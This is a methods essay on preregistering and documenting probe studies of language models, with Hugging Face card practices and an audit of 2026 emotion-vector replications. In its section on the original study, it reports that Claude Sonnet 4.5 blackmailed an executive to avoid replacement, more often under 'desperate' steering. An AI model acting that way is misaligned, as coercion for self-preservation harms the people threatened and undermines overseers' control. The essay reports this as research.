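Most of the plan is the same for every study in a series, so the researcher can write it once. For the sentiment pipeline and 12 models, it might look like this:

| Item | For the whole series | For each study |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | At least six of the 12 models represent sentiment | Any prediction about this model in particular |
| Models | The list of 12, or a rule for adding new ones | Checkpoint hash and bits per parameter |
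| Stimuli | The 400 sentences and their split | Chat template, if the model uses one |
| Layer | The layer closest to 60% of the model's depth | The layer number this gives |
| Null | 999 label shuffles, the same for every model | Any additional baseline |
| Family and correction | All 12 tests, Holm's procedure at 0.05 | None |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 12 models | One run per model |
| Failures | Publish every result on one list | Checks that can void a run |

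A checkpoint is a saved set of model weights, and a hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so a published hash lets readers confirm which version the researcher tested. The researcher can also publish a hash of the test sentences and keep the sentences private until the study is over.

Researchers tend to look for bugs only when a score disappoints them, so the rule for failed runs should void a run only if it fails a check that doesn't depend on the probe's score. One such check is whether the extraction code reproduces the model's usual next-token predictions.

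In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) used such checks in a study of how small language models learn a grammatical rule during training and then lose it. They registered 42 predictions and listed every outcome, of which 22 were passes, 12 were failures and 8 could not be scored because a validity check failed. They voided one result that would have counted as a success because an edit to the training data had damaged two unrelated skills in two of three runs. The failures include both predictions from their theory of how often a rule must appear in the training data to survive. Because the paper doesn't list only the successes, readers can calculate that 65% of the scoreable predictions passed.

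### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro designed a registration template for behavioural experiments on AI agents, and much of it applies to probes. Researchers give the exact model version, which for an open-weight model means the checkpoint hash and any quantisation scheme. They include the full text of every prompt, because small changes in wording can affect the results. They also state the main outcome, the statistical test, the threshold and the rules for excluding data, and label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory. For a probe study, the registration also needs to specify the token position, the rule for choosing layers, the type of probe and its regularisation, the null, and the family of comparisons.

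The template allows staged designs, in which researchers run a pilot and choose the next step by a rule they fixed in advance. In Vaccaro's example, the researchers make the context 500 tokens longer if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder questions if it is above 90%. A probe researcher could similarly plan to replace the sentences with a reserve set if a word-count classifier separates the two classes well.

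Researchers also have to disclose how many prompts they tried during piloting, which models they tested during development, and whether early results influenced the hypotheses. Vaccaro points out that trying 15 prompts before settling on one isn't necessarily misconduct. But the researcher may have picked that prompt because it gave the expected result, so readers need to know about the others.

For probes, the history of pilot runs should also list the sentences used, so that readers can tell whether the final test reuses them. Choosing the token and layer that did best in the pilot inflates their score on the pilot sentences, but not on new ones.

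Finally, researchers confirm that they haven't started collecting data. Vaccaro acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee honesty, but it makes a false statement more damaging to the researchers' reputations.

### When the model is already public

Researchers register a clinical trial before its outcomes exist, but they could run a probe on an open-weight model before registering the study. The model may already be on their disk, and a probe takes minutes to run. They could see an AUROC of 0.68 on Monday and register a prediction on Tuesday that it will exceed 0.60.

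The table below lists remedies in order of the protection they offer, from weakest to strongest. A commit is a dated snapshot of files in the version-control system git.

| Remedy | What readers can verify | What the author could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Commit in a private repository | Nothing until the author shares it | Backdate or rewrite the plan |
| Commit in a public repository | Changes made after someone else copied it | Run the test first |
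| Timestamp from a third party | That the plan existed by that date | Run the test first |
| Sealed test set | That the scored data match a hash published earlier | Open the set secretly, unless someone else holds it |
| Model not yet released | That outsiders couldn't have tested it | Hide an unwelcome result |

A git date comes from the author's own computer, so a private commit is mainly useful to the author. A registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) provides an independent date. That date shows when the plan existed, but the author may already have seen results before writing it.

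Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, used software to seal the test data for two of three studies of neural networks trained on simulated fluid flow. The loading code opened the data only if the frozen evaluation script was running and the registration was committed and unchanged. Modgil also committed a hash of every network before testing it. The last study's registration required at least four of five newly trained networks to succeed. Only three did, so the verdict was "partially supported", which Modgil had defined in advance. Because authors can bypass their own software, this kind of seal mostly guards against accidents and temptation. It would be stronger if a colleague held the test data.

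Sealed data also don't help if the researcher has already selected the networks. In Modgil's second study, the networks used for exploration would have passed one of the registered tests on the sealed data, but newly trained ones failed it.

Waiting for a new model is the strongest option. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) credit Thomas and colleagues with confirming a result on the first eligible model released after the Thomas group's plan, and call this stricter than Xu and Chen's own standard. This approach suits a growing series. The researcher can freeze the pipeline and commit to running it on, say, the next chat model with 1 to 10 billion parameters from any of five named developers. The plan should exclude fine-tuned copies of models already tested, since results may carry over to them.

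New sentences may be enough to test a claim about one public model, because a lucky score on the old sentences doesn't carry over to new ones. Testing a claim about language models in general also requires new models.

Researchers can register a study and still break its rules. Xu and Chen ran four registered studies of harnesses, meaning the prompts, token limits and retry rules around a language model. They registered the fourth with OSF but forgot to commit a required set of hashes before the first replication run. They logged the deviation, so readers can see exactly which rule they broke. They also took the strict step of presenting all of that study's results as descriptive, though they still reported the planned confidence intervals.

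### A series on quantisation and welfare indicators

A 2026 series on Qwen3-4B includes an unusually detailed plan for a probe study. The researcher asked whether quantisation changes the model's welfare indicators. These are responses that might matter if the model has any welfare, such as expressing distress or leaving a conversation when given the option.

Study 1 measured only behaviour. Its registered primary endpoint, or main outcome, was how often the model used a tool to leave aversive conversations. Quantisation made no detectable difference to this rate. At both 8 and 4 bits, the 90% confidence interval for the change lay within 12.7 percentage points of zero. However, at 4 bits a significant number of individual test items changed outcome, and a judge model's frustration ratings rose by 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 10. Without a registered primary endpoint, the researcher could easily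 have presented the rise in frustration as the main finding. They called it suggestive because it was a secondary result from an underpowered test.

Study 2 tests whether the activations changed even though the main behaviour didn't. The researcher trained two linear probes on the 16-bit model. One predicts from earlier turns whether the model will leave, and the other separates conversations with high frustration ratings from those with low ratings. The researcher planned to freeze both probes and run identical text through the 8-bit and 4-bit models. If a probe became less accurate, the activations must have changed.

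Quantisation probably makes most probes slightly less accurate, so a drop in accuracy might have nothing to do with welfare. The researcher therefore trained control probes to identify the task in the same conversations. For frustration, the registered statistic is the welfare probe's change in accuracy minus the control's. The researcher decided before training to use the control whose AUROC was closest to the welfare probes' average of 0.913, because a much easier control might lose less accuracy just because it is easier. The researcher added these controls after a language model reviewed the draft plan, and recorded the change with a date.

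The primary family has four tests, one for each of two probes at each of two levels of precision, and uses Holm's correction. Each of five secondary measures has its own family of two tests. Two measures of degenerate output form another family, and seven tests for a trend across precision levels form the last. Each of the eight families has a 5% error rate. If quantisation changed nothing and the families were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 34%, so readers should give the primary family much more weight than the others.

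The same problem affects the hypothesis that activations and behaviour diverge on at least one of three pairs of measures. A pair counts as diverging only if one measure changes significantly and the other is statistically equivalent to no change. This is stricter than treating any non-significant result as no change. But the plan doesn't correct across the families involved. If nothing had changed and all the results were independent, the chance of a false divergence would still be about 17%.

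The researcher chose layer 18 using a rule written beforehand and only 16-bit data, then kept that choice fixed. They also tested a direction for refusal, but excluded it from the confirmatory tests because its AUROC was 0.618, below the 0.70 the plan required.

The hardest part was the set of conversations meant to cause frustration. The draft plan required the distress direction to correlate with frustration ratings from Study 1, but 75.5% of the 16-bit model's ratings were exactly zero, so the researcher wrote new conversations in which the criticism escalates. Before the first pilot, they set five targets for the spread of the ratings. The first pilot missed two, so they revised the two patterns of criticism responsible. The second pilot met all five, although it met one only narrowly, with 10.7% of ratings in the top third of the scale against a target of at least 10%.

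This kind of revision is unlikely to bias the comparison. The targets concern how much frustration the 16-bit model expresses, not how quantisation affects it, and the researcher reports generating no quantised responses during tuning. The plan also calls for new conversations from every version, including the 16-bit one, so a chance result in the pilot wouldn't create a difference between them.

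The main weakness is that the researcher already had every quantised version and the conversations from Study 1. Dated public commits and automated checks of the frozen files make later changes easier to detect, but readers have to trust that the researcher didn't look at the quantised activations first. Repeating the study on a model released after the plan would remove most of this doubt.

### A compression programme with 17 negative results

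*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) describes a programme in which an AI research agent tested ideas from physics for making language models smaller. The results go into a catalogue that the agent can add to but shouldn't delete from. Each abandoned idea needs a note on the lessons learned. By September 2026 the catalogue contained 18 concluded studies, 17 of them negative. The paper describes only some of these in detail but reports the full count, which readers need to judge the one positive result.

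In one study, the agent predicted that attention would decay exponentially with the distance between tokens in 65–85% of GPT-2-medium's attention heads. An exponential curve gave the best fit in only two of 384 heads. The agent then shelved the idea rather than reinterpreting it, as the registered rule for failed ideas required.

The programme's threshold was less strict than it sounds. It required an effect to exceed the noise by three standard deviations, which normally means a one-sided p-value of about 0.001. But in a comparison of two methods with three random seeds each, Lu converted this to a t-statistic of 4.5. With so few seeds, that corresponds to a one-sided p-value between about 0.005 and 0.023, depending on how much the variances differ.

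Lu relies on git dates to show that the predictions came first, and notes that signed commits or external timestamps would protect better against deliberate tampering. Two of the pilots ran and produced verdicts within about 15 minutes. When experiments are this quick, a git date can't rule out an earlier, unrecorded run.

The agent also had a script, called a hook, that was supposed to block a paper if its registration was missing or too late, but nobody had connected it. Lu found no evidence that it had ever been active, but also no records that could prove it had never run. Even if connected, the hook would have approved almost any paper while appearing to check it. The part that looks for quantitative claims found none in the manuscript, and in a separate test it read the "K" in "50K tokens" as kelvin.

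A researcher can test an enforcement script by giving it a case it should reject. The quantisation series uses a similar check, a weekly automated job that confirms the first pilot still fails its targets.

### An error that survived registration

One of Lu's registered predictions was that, across the 24 layers of GPT-2-medium, the share of attention heads whose attention decays as a stretched exponential would correlate with the entropy of the activations entering part of the layer. The prediction would pass if the correlation was at least 0.40, and the agent found 0.523.

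The attention measurements were wrong because the code had padded every text to 512 positions with end-of-text tokens, and this padding made up 84% of positions on average. When Lu excluded it, the correlation fell to 0.047. The curve that fitted most heads in the middle layer also changed, from a power law (15 of 16 heads) to a stretched exponential (12 of 16), but the exponential prediction still failed.

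The plan had fixed the threshold and the analysis, but the agent applied both to faulty data. The registered analysis was also too lenient because it resampled random seeds, giving a t-statistic of 177.6, when the claim was about variation between layers. Treating the 24 layers as independent puts the original correlation 2.66 standard errors above zero, below the programme's requirement of three. Registering a poor analysis can make it look more convincing, because the author can truthfully say they chose it in advance.

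Two registrations called for one million tokens from a dataset split that contains only about 250,000, and at least one of these plans had been through two rounds of external review. A dry run with random labels before registration would have revealed the shortage. The researcher could also use that run to print some of the inputs and count the padding tokens.

Repeating a study with the same code may not reveal an error in the pipeline. Xu and Chen deliberately introduced six defects into their pipeline, and in nine of 20 evaluable cases a replication reproduced the distortion. Their project began with an error in which the code had been sending the correct answers to the model as part of the conversation. Replication missed this because every run had the same defect. They found it by inspecting the inputs, checking token counts and comparing the results with trivial baselines.

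### Does registration reduce false findings?

Some evidence on registration comes from medicine. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large, publicly funded US trials on cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, the year the ClinicalTrials.gov registry opened, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two did. Registration makes it harder to switch outcomes after seeing the results, which could explain much of the fall. But other things changed too. For example, better standard care may have made new treatments harder to distinguish from existing ones.

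Psychology shows a similar contrast between ordinary papers and registered reports, which a journal reviews and provisionally accepts before the researchers have results. Anne Scheel and colleagues reported in 2021 that 44% of 71 registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Some of the gap may come from the choice of topic, since many registered reports were replications. The format also guarantees that a null result will be published, which registering a plan alone doesn't.

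The evidence for registration alone is weaker. Vaccaro cites early findings that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results. But one of the studies Vaccaro cites, by Olmo van den Akker and colleagues, compared 193 registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and found neither smaller effects nor more null results. The registered studies did have larger samples and more often included a power analysis.

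Researchers also depart from their plans without telling readers. Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 studies with a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none.

For a probe series, this suggests that publishing all the results is at least as important as dating the plan. A researcher can commit to this publicly by posting a list of the planned tests on the day of registration, with the results left blank.

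### Cost, exploration and gaming

Registration takes time, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite evidence that it can cause stress and lengthen projects, although researchers who have used it generally recommend it. Registering a series takes less work per study, because one plan covers most of what each study needs.

A related objection, which Vaccaro attributes to Horton and colleagues, is that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. Systematic reviews offer a precedent, since reviewers commonly register their plans even though the studies are already public and they could have read them first.

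Researchers who worry that fixed plans discourage unexpected discoveries can still explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. They can then register a test of anything interesting. In the quantisation series, for example, the questions registered for Study 2 came from the secondary results of Study 1. A complete log of the runs may be enough for a researcher who only wants to find out which models are worth studying.

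Sharing code lets others reproduce the published analysis, but it doesn't replace a plan. As Vaccaro notes, shared code doesn't show the versions the researcher tried and abandoned.

The hardest problem to prevent is gaming, where a researcher explores widely, registers only the analysis that worked and lies about the pilot history. If the registered test reuses the same sentences, it will pass. If it uses new sentences and the effect isn't real, it has a 5% chance of passing. The researcher could still try new sets in secret, and after 14 attempts would have about an even chance of at least one pass. Having someone else write the test sentences after registration would prevent this, provided the researcher gets only one set.

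## Documenting a series on a model hub

Someone who finds a probe card through a hub's search page will learn about a registration, a failed run or a corrected p-value only if the card mentions or links to it. Authors on Hugging Face have several places to put this information, but very few suit it well.

### What the hub records

The main part of a card is free text, where an author can include the number of tests. The metadata at the top of the file is more useful for finding related cards, because visitors can filter models by it. Hugging Face lets authors add any tag, so every card in a series could share one. If the cards link to the same paper, visitors can also list all the models whose cards link to it. The new_version field makes the hub display a link to the latest version of a model, which would help if an author had to replace a card.

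The base_model field names the model that a repository derives from, and visitors can list all the repositories derived from a given model. The hub recognises four relationships: a fine-tuned model, an adapter (a small set of extra weights), a quantised copy and a merge of several models. None of these describes a probe, so readers can't get an accurate count of a model's probes from the list of derived repositories.

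The hub stores files with Git, so readers can usually see earlier versions of a card, but authors can erase that history. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* page suggests squashing the history of repositories with very many commits, which replaces all the commits with one and can't be undone. For a more durable record, an author can request a DOI, a permanent identifier. According to Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* page, it comes with metadata such as the version and creation date. Once a repository has a DOI, only Hugging Face staff can delete it, according to a reply to nioni in the site's forum thread *Delete a repository with DOI*.

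### The evaluation-results format

Hugging Face launched a structured format for evaluation scores on 5 February 2026 (*Changelog*, 2026). In early December, its *Evaluation Results* page still described the format as a work in progress. Each result must include the benchmark dataset, the task within it, and the score. It can also include the dataset version, the date, a link to the source, free-text notes, and a token showing that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's service.

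The format has no field for a null, a confidence interval or a count of tests. An author could write "best of 32 layers" in the notes, but software couldn't reliably find and use that number.

Most probe scores can't use the format because the dataset has to be a benchmark that Hugging Face has approved. A researcher could ask to register the 400 sentences from the sentiment study. One page on the hub would then collect the scores of every model tested on them, including scores that other people submit, which is close to what a series needs. But results can disappear from that page, so a table of 12 models might once have had 20. The benchmark's maintainers can hide a model, after which the hub re-ranks the others, and a model's author can reject a score that someone else proposes.

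An older metadata format accepts any metric name and value. *Replicating Anthropic's Emotion Vectors on an Open-Source 4B Model* (rain1955) uses it on the Gemma-4-E4B card to store "Emotions Tested" as a metric of type "count" with the value 9. An author could record "Tests run" in the same way, with the value 240. This is makeshift, because the metadata has no machine-readable indication that the number affects how to interpret the scores next to it.

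An author can also keep a fuller record outside the model's page. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and public database for evaluation results. The format has fields for standard errors and confidence intervals, and a place for extra details, where an author could put the null and the number of tests. Nobody can change a record once it is accepted, and contributors handle errors through separate corrections and retractions. The database keeps conflicting results, such as two scores for LLaMA 65B on the same benchmark, 63.7 and 48.8, which came from different evaluation software.

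People don't always fill in the fields they are given. Across the 31 source formats in the database, an average of only 30% of records included the sample size.

A score on the hub can link to its full record, as the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains. The coalition's converter supports only four benchmarks, none of them for probes, but a probe author can add a link to the card's text by hand.

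### What authors put on their cards

The first large study of card contents, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), found 32,111 cards among 74,970 models in data from October 2022. A keyword search found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models had one, with a median length of 238 words.

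Popular models tend to have longer model cards. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the most downloaded 10% of 66,909 models with the bottom 80% and found median card lengths of 451 and 234 words, respectively.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a tool that converts each model's public information into a standard inventory. Across 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, the average score for model-card documentation was 19.5%. The inventories included datasets for 39.4% of models and technical limitations for 16.7%. The limitations figure is close to the 17.4% from 2022, but the samples and methods differ too much to establish a trend.

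The tool probably caused some of the gaps. It found no metrics or intended uses for any of the 97,940 models, even though many cards have tables of scores. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

Neither of the two 2026 studies was designed to cover probe cards. Wu and colleagues excluded repositories smaller than 300 mebibytes. A linear probe for activations of 2,048 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes, so a repository containing only probes would almost never be large enough to include. None of these studies measured how often authors report the number of tests they ran, so the share of probe cards that report it is unknown.

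*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published benchmark results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. Authors who omit the settings of a run they report seem unlikely to say how many other runs they left out.

### Two probe cards

*LLM Guardrails Probing*, the card with probes for unsafe content, helpfully lists eight models on one page instead of giving each its own card. It also gives the rule for choosing layers and describes a file of cross-validation scores for every layer, so a reader can see whether the best layer stands out or is nearly tied with others.

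A reader can't tell from the card whether the author tried other models or concepts. The main results table covers only four of the eight listed models, and separate charts compare probes with models built to detect unsafe content. The card gives no null scores or intervals.

The card also lists the same checkpoint, gemma-3-4b-pt, for both the instruction-tuned and base versions of Gemma 3 4B, although Google uses "pt" for pretrained models. On Russian text, the two rows have F1 scores of 0.702 and 0.398, and the card attributes the higher score to instruction tuning. That explanation may be right if the label is a typing error, but if both rows used the same weights, something else caused the difference. A checkpoint hash would show which weights each row used.

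The second card, *Geometric Frame Probes*, contains two adapters that write text intended to shift a model's activations along five directions. The card names the three models that scored the text during training but doesn't state how many the author tried. It also notes that each adapter has its own card, so someone counting cards would find three for one piece of work.

The number of models tried appears only in the companion article that the card cites, Maresova (2026), *The Geometry of “As an AI, I Don’t Have Feelings”*. The article reports that an experiment succeeded on 4 of 16 models, but it also lists four other outcomes with 6, 4, 2 and 2 models, which brings the total to 18. Some models may fall into two categories, or Maresova may have added two models after writing the total. The success rate is 25% with 16 models and 22% with 18, so the discrepancy hardly changes the conclusion,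 but a table with one row per model would have prevented it.

Maresova deserves credit for reporting the failures, and the article links to a repository described there as covering all the experiments, successful or not. But the 16 models belong to the article's own experiment, which is separate from the adapter training. It remains unknown how many models the author tried as scorers for the adapters.

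### What other fields ask researchers to share

Brain researchers can upload unthresholded maps, which give the test statistic at every voxel, to the public site NeuroVault. Figures in papers often show only the voxels that passed the significance threshold. Researchers needed the complete maps to compare the 70 fMRI teams' statistics with their yes-or-no answers.

Complete results also let other people combine weak evidence. Suppose five researchers probe the same model for the same concept, each with their own 100 test sentences, and all get an AUROC of 0.58. Each score is about 1.38 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 0.08, so none of the five would be published if researchers reported only significant results. Combined, the scores are 1.38 × √5, or about 3.1, standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 0.001.

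The Organization for Human Brain Mapping has also published a reporting checklist called COBIDAS. One item is a complete list of the effects that researchers tested, including those they left out of the paper. A probe card could provide the same information with one sentence and a link.

Geneticists commonly deposit summary statistics, which give the estimated effect, standard error and p-value for every variant in a study, including the millions that weren't significant. The GWAS Catalog, a public database, hosts many of these files. Sharing them was controversial for a time because researchers showed in 2008 that someone with a person's DNA profile could use published group frequencies to tell whether that person had taken part in a study. The US National Institutes of Health then restricted access to such data for about ten years.

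Probe scores carry no such risk, and the files are small. For 240 tests at 32 layers each, a complete table has 7,680 rows and takes up less than a megabyte. With the table, a reader can choose a different family of tests, apply another correction or calculate the inflation factor λ, none of which is possible from 30 cards about the significant results.

A journal has gone further and made authors describe their wider work. In Rudan, Song and colleagues (2025), *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, the journal's editors respond to the flood of formulaic papers from open datasets such as NHANES. Authors who submit an analysis of such a dataset have to declare:

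- every paper that each co-author has published in the previous three years from this kind of data;
- what makes the study original;
- all other publications on similar questions in the same dataset;
- how they dealt with multiple testing;
- how far they used AI chatbots, and for which parts of the paper.

A short section of the paper summarises these declarations, and a supplementary table gives the details. The editors say they will tell reviewers about the rules and assess after a year how well the rules work.

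The first declaration is the most relevant to a probe series, though the editors introduced it to detect paper mills, which sell authorship of fake or poor papers. It covers only published papers, so it would leave out 210 of the 240 tests in the running example. The question on multiple testing covers whether the threshold is suitably strict, but not how many tests it should account for. A hub that adopted these rules would need to add a question about unpublished runs.

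### A specimen card

The entry below is for a fictional study that probes 12 models for formality. The researcher registered the token, the layer rule and the family of tests in advance, and tested each model on 50 formal and 50 informal sentences. The last column shows where each item could go on Hugging Face today. "Proposal" means the hub has no field for the item, although an author can still write it in the card's text.

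| Item | Entry | Where it can go now |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Example-8B-Chat, 16-bit, with checkpoint hash | Existing field for the name; proposal for the hash |
| Series | formality-probes-2026 | Existing field (a custom tag) |
| Position | 7th of 12 models | Proposal |
| Claim | The activations carry some information about formality, possibly only word choice | Card text |
| Tests run | 12 registered; 96 in a pilot on one model, using other sentences | Proposal; the older format can store a count |
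| Models tried and dropped | 12 tried; one void because the extraction code failed a check; none dropped because of its score | Proposal |
| Sibling and negative results | Link to one table: 4 significant, 7 not significant, 1 void | Link in card text; proposal for a dedicated field |
| Registration | Link to the plan on OSF, 3 November 2026 | Link in card text; proposal for a dedicated field |
| Null | 999 label shuffles, of which 4 scored 0.65 or higher; a word-count classifier scores 0.58 | Proposal |
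| Raw result | AUROC 0.65, 95% interval 0.54 to 0.76, p = 0.005 | Score field only for approved benchmarks; proposal for the rest |
| Corrected result | p = 0.045 (Holm, 12 tests) | Proposal |
| Change log | 20 November: first version. 2 December: corrected p changed from 0.040 to 0.045 because the first version left out the void run | Git records file changes; proposal for a readable log |

A reader can check most of this. The raw p-value is (1 + 4)/1,000. It is the fourth smallest of the 12, so Holm's procedure multiplies it by 9. The first version of the card multiplied it by 8 because it used a family of 11 tests instead of the registered 12.

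The word-count score of 0.58 is inside the probe's interval, so the study hasn't established that the activations contain anything about formality beyond the choice of words. If the card reported only the AUROC and the raw p-value, the result would look considerably stronger.

The table of all 12 results should be in a separate repository, preferably with a DOI, that every card links to. If the author adds models later, they can publish a new version of the table instead of editing 12 cards. The old version should stay available because the corrected p-values on the existing cards depend on it.

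### Burden and enforcement

Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. At that rate, 240 cards would take 160 hours. A series needs much less work because most of the specimen entry is the same for every model, and the pipeline already has the scores, hashes and counts and can write them to the card when a run finishes.

Automation has worked for another neglected part of model cards. In the 2022 data, only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and model-building tools had written about 85% of those sections. But software can also fill a field with placeholder text. Erfan and colleagues found a description in almost every inventory, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained anything more. A pipeline should therefore fill in the numbers and links, and the author should write the claim and the reasons for exclusions.

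Researchers have some incentive to write better model cards. After Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to models, downloads of those models rose moderately compared with similar models. But they tested detailed cards in general, so their result gives no reason to expect that listing seven failures on a card will increase downloads of a researcher's probes.

Hugging Face does not currently require a card to publish a model, but its release advice mentions a button that imports a card template. Adding a second template for probe studies would be an easy improvement, though Reuel and colleagues warn that reporting checklists take a lot of effort and that few people have adopted this kind of documentation. Their own system accepts incomplete records and relies on linked registrations to document pilot runs and other decisions made before an evaluation.

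Accepting incomplete records makes sense for most fields, since a card without the chat template is still useful. The number of tests is different because authors who ran the most tests have the most to gain by omitting it. The hub could display "number of tests: not stated" on any card that reports a probe score without a count. This would take authors no time and remind readers that the p-value may need correction.

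Journals and conferences can refuse papers that lack a declaration, as the *Journal of Global Health* now does, but many probe cards never become papers. Funders and employers could require a results table for work they pay for. None of them can easily check how many tests were run.

The owner of a set of test sentences could get a complete count of submissions, including failures, by publishing the sentences without labels, having researchers submit a probe's score for each one, and calculating the AUROC themselves. Researchers could still guess the labels of easy sentences or try out probes on other data, but they couldn't make repeated official attempts without the owner knowing unless they used several accounts.

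## Judging a published series: the emotion-vector replications of 2026

Between April and September 2026, researchers separately published at least eight studies that tested one paper's claims about emotions on open-weight models. Most used nearly the same pipeline. A reader can audit them by checking how many tests researchers ran for each headline result, what the studies share, what results a suitable null produces, and which claims recur when researchers choose models, texts and layers independently.

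### The original study

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied the company's closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). The model wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. To get an "emotion vector" for each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations from the 50th token of each story onward, averaged the results over all stories about that emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

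About two-thirds of the way through the model, the first principal component of the 171 vectors tracked valence (how pleasant an emotion is). It had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings, which were available for 45 of the emotions. The second component tracked arousal, or intensity, with a correlation of 0.66. The arrangement of the vectors was fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones. These results did not surprise Sofroniew and colleagues, who thought a simple embedding model might show similar structure and treated the geometry as a sanity check.

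Their main finding was that steering with the vectors changed the model's behaviour. In one scenario, the model can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so 22% of the time without steering, 72% with the "desperate" vector added and 0% with "calm" added. They also used 35 of the vectors to steer the model's preferences between activities. Vectors whose activation had correlated more strongly with preference before steering tended to raise preference more when added (r = 0.85).

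### Eight studies on open-weight models

The smallest study is rain1955's card, which covers nine emotions in Gemma-4-E4B. Another card, *Gemotions*, covers all 171 emotions in a 4-bit version of Gemma-4-31B. Its companion article, *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), describes the same work. Hong's blog post *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* covers Llama 3.1 8B, and Hong's *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (2026) gives a fuller account. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested two models on two sets of stories.

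Jeong wrote two of the studies, both on small models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) covers nine models, and *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) covers twelve. A forum post, *Grounded self-interpretation of functional emotional states in LLMs*, describes a research programme on seven models. Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) follows the original method most closely, using Gemma-2-27B before any chat training.

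| Study | Models | Emotions | Who wrote the texts | Layer | Null | Headline | Failure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain1955 | Gemma-4-E4B | 9 | The same model | Two-thirds depth | None | First component is valence, judged by eye | No |
| *Gemotions* | Gemma-4-31B, 4-bit | 171 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 11 layers, all reported | None | First component is valence at every layer, judged by eye | Second component isn't arousal |
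| Hong | Llama 3.1 8B | 171 | Apparently the same model | Two-thirds depth | None | Most of 11 checks passed | Steering sign wrong for 32 of 35 emotions |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B, Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | Both models | Best layer, all reported | Standard p-values only | Valence r = 0.76 and 0.83 | Weak arousal; valence fades in later Gemma layers |
| Jeong, nine models | Small models from several families | 20 | The models, plus prepared passages | Middle | Neutral sentences | Steering worked in 37 of 40 scenarios | Opposite emotions don't point in opposite directions |
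| Jeong, twelve models | Six families, base and chat | 21 | Prepared passages | Greatest separation | None for the geometry | Five families agree, ρ = 0.74–0.92 | Gemma-3 1B doesn't fit; settings matter greatly |
| *Grounded self-interpretation* | Seven models | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Valence r = 0.848–0.998 | First type of vector gave r = −0.05 |
| Hollowell | Gemma-2-27B, base | 171 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two-thirds depth, all reported | Shuffled ratings; input embeddings | Valence r = 0.72 | Arousal not counted as replicated |

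Seven of the eight report a failure of some kind, which is much better than a series of cards that only show successes. Counting pages would overestimate the evidence, though, because three of the studies have two pages each. One of these is Hollowell's, whose vectors have their own card, *Gemma Emotion Vectors*, by adamhollowell. That card includes a file with the embedding null, so anyone who downloads the vectors can compare the two.

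### How many tests lie behind each headline

For one layer fixed in advance, a correlation with human ratings reaches p = 0.05 at about 0.67 with nine emotions, 0.29 with 45 and 0.15 with 171. A Bonferroni correction for 40 layers raises the threshold to about 0.89 with nine emotions and 0.25 with 171. Both thresholds for 171 are somewhat too low because the list contains many near-synonyms, such as "afraid" and "scared", which aren't independent observations.

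rain1955 used the original's two-thirds rule for the layer but calculated no correlation with ratings. The card's scores still allow a rough test. The three clearly pleasant emotions (calm, happy and loving) are all at one end of the first component. If the order of the nine emotions were random, this would happen with probability 2/84, or 0.024. That is modest evidence, and allowing for a search over two components raises the p-value to 0.048.

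Van der Ben and colleagues report every layer for both models and both sets of stories, for a total of 142 correlations for valence and 142 for arousal. With 171 emotions and 40 independent layers that had no true correlation, the largest absolute correlation would average about 0.19, so choosing the best layer can't explain a peak of 0.83. But that choice does favor these models in comparisons with Claude, whose 0.81 comes from the layer used for most analyses in the Claude study. At two-thirds depth, Apertus-8B scores 0.69 on its own stories and 0.57 on Gemma's, compared with 0.76 at its best layer.

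Hong chose Llama 3.1 8B because it did best in a smaller trial. The post says the trial covered five models but names six. Two of the 11 checks failed at first and passed once Hong corrected the scoring. In one, the code had looked for each emotion word without the leading space that the model's vocabulary uses, and fixing this raised the count from 9 to 57 out of 171. The other had used an outdated list of pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Hong discloses both corrections, and they look right.

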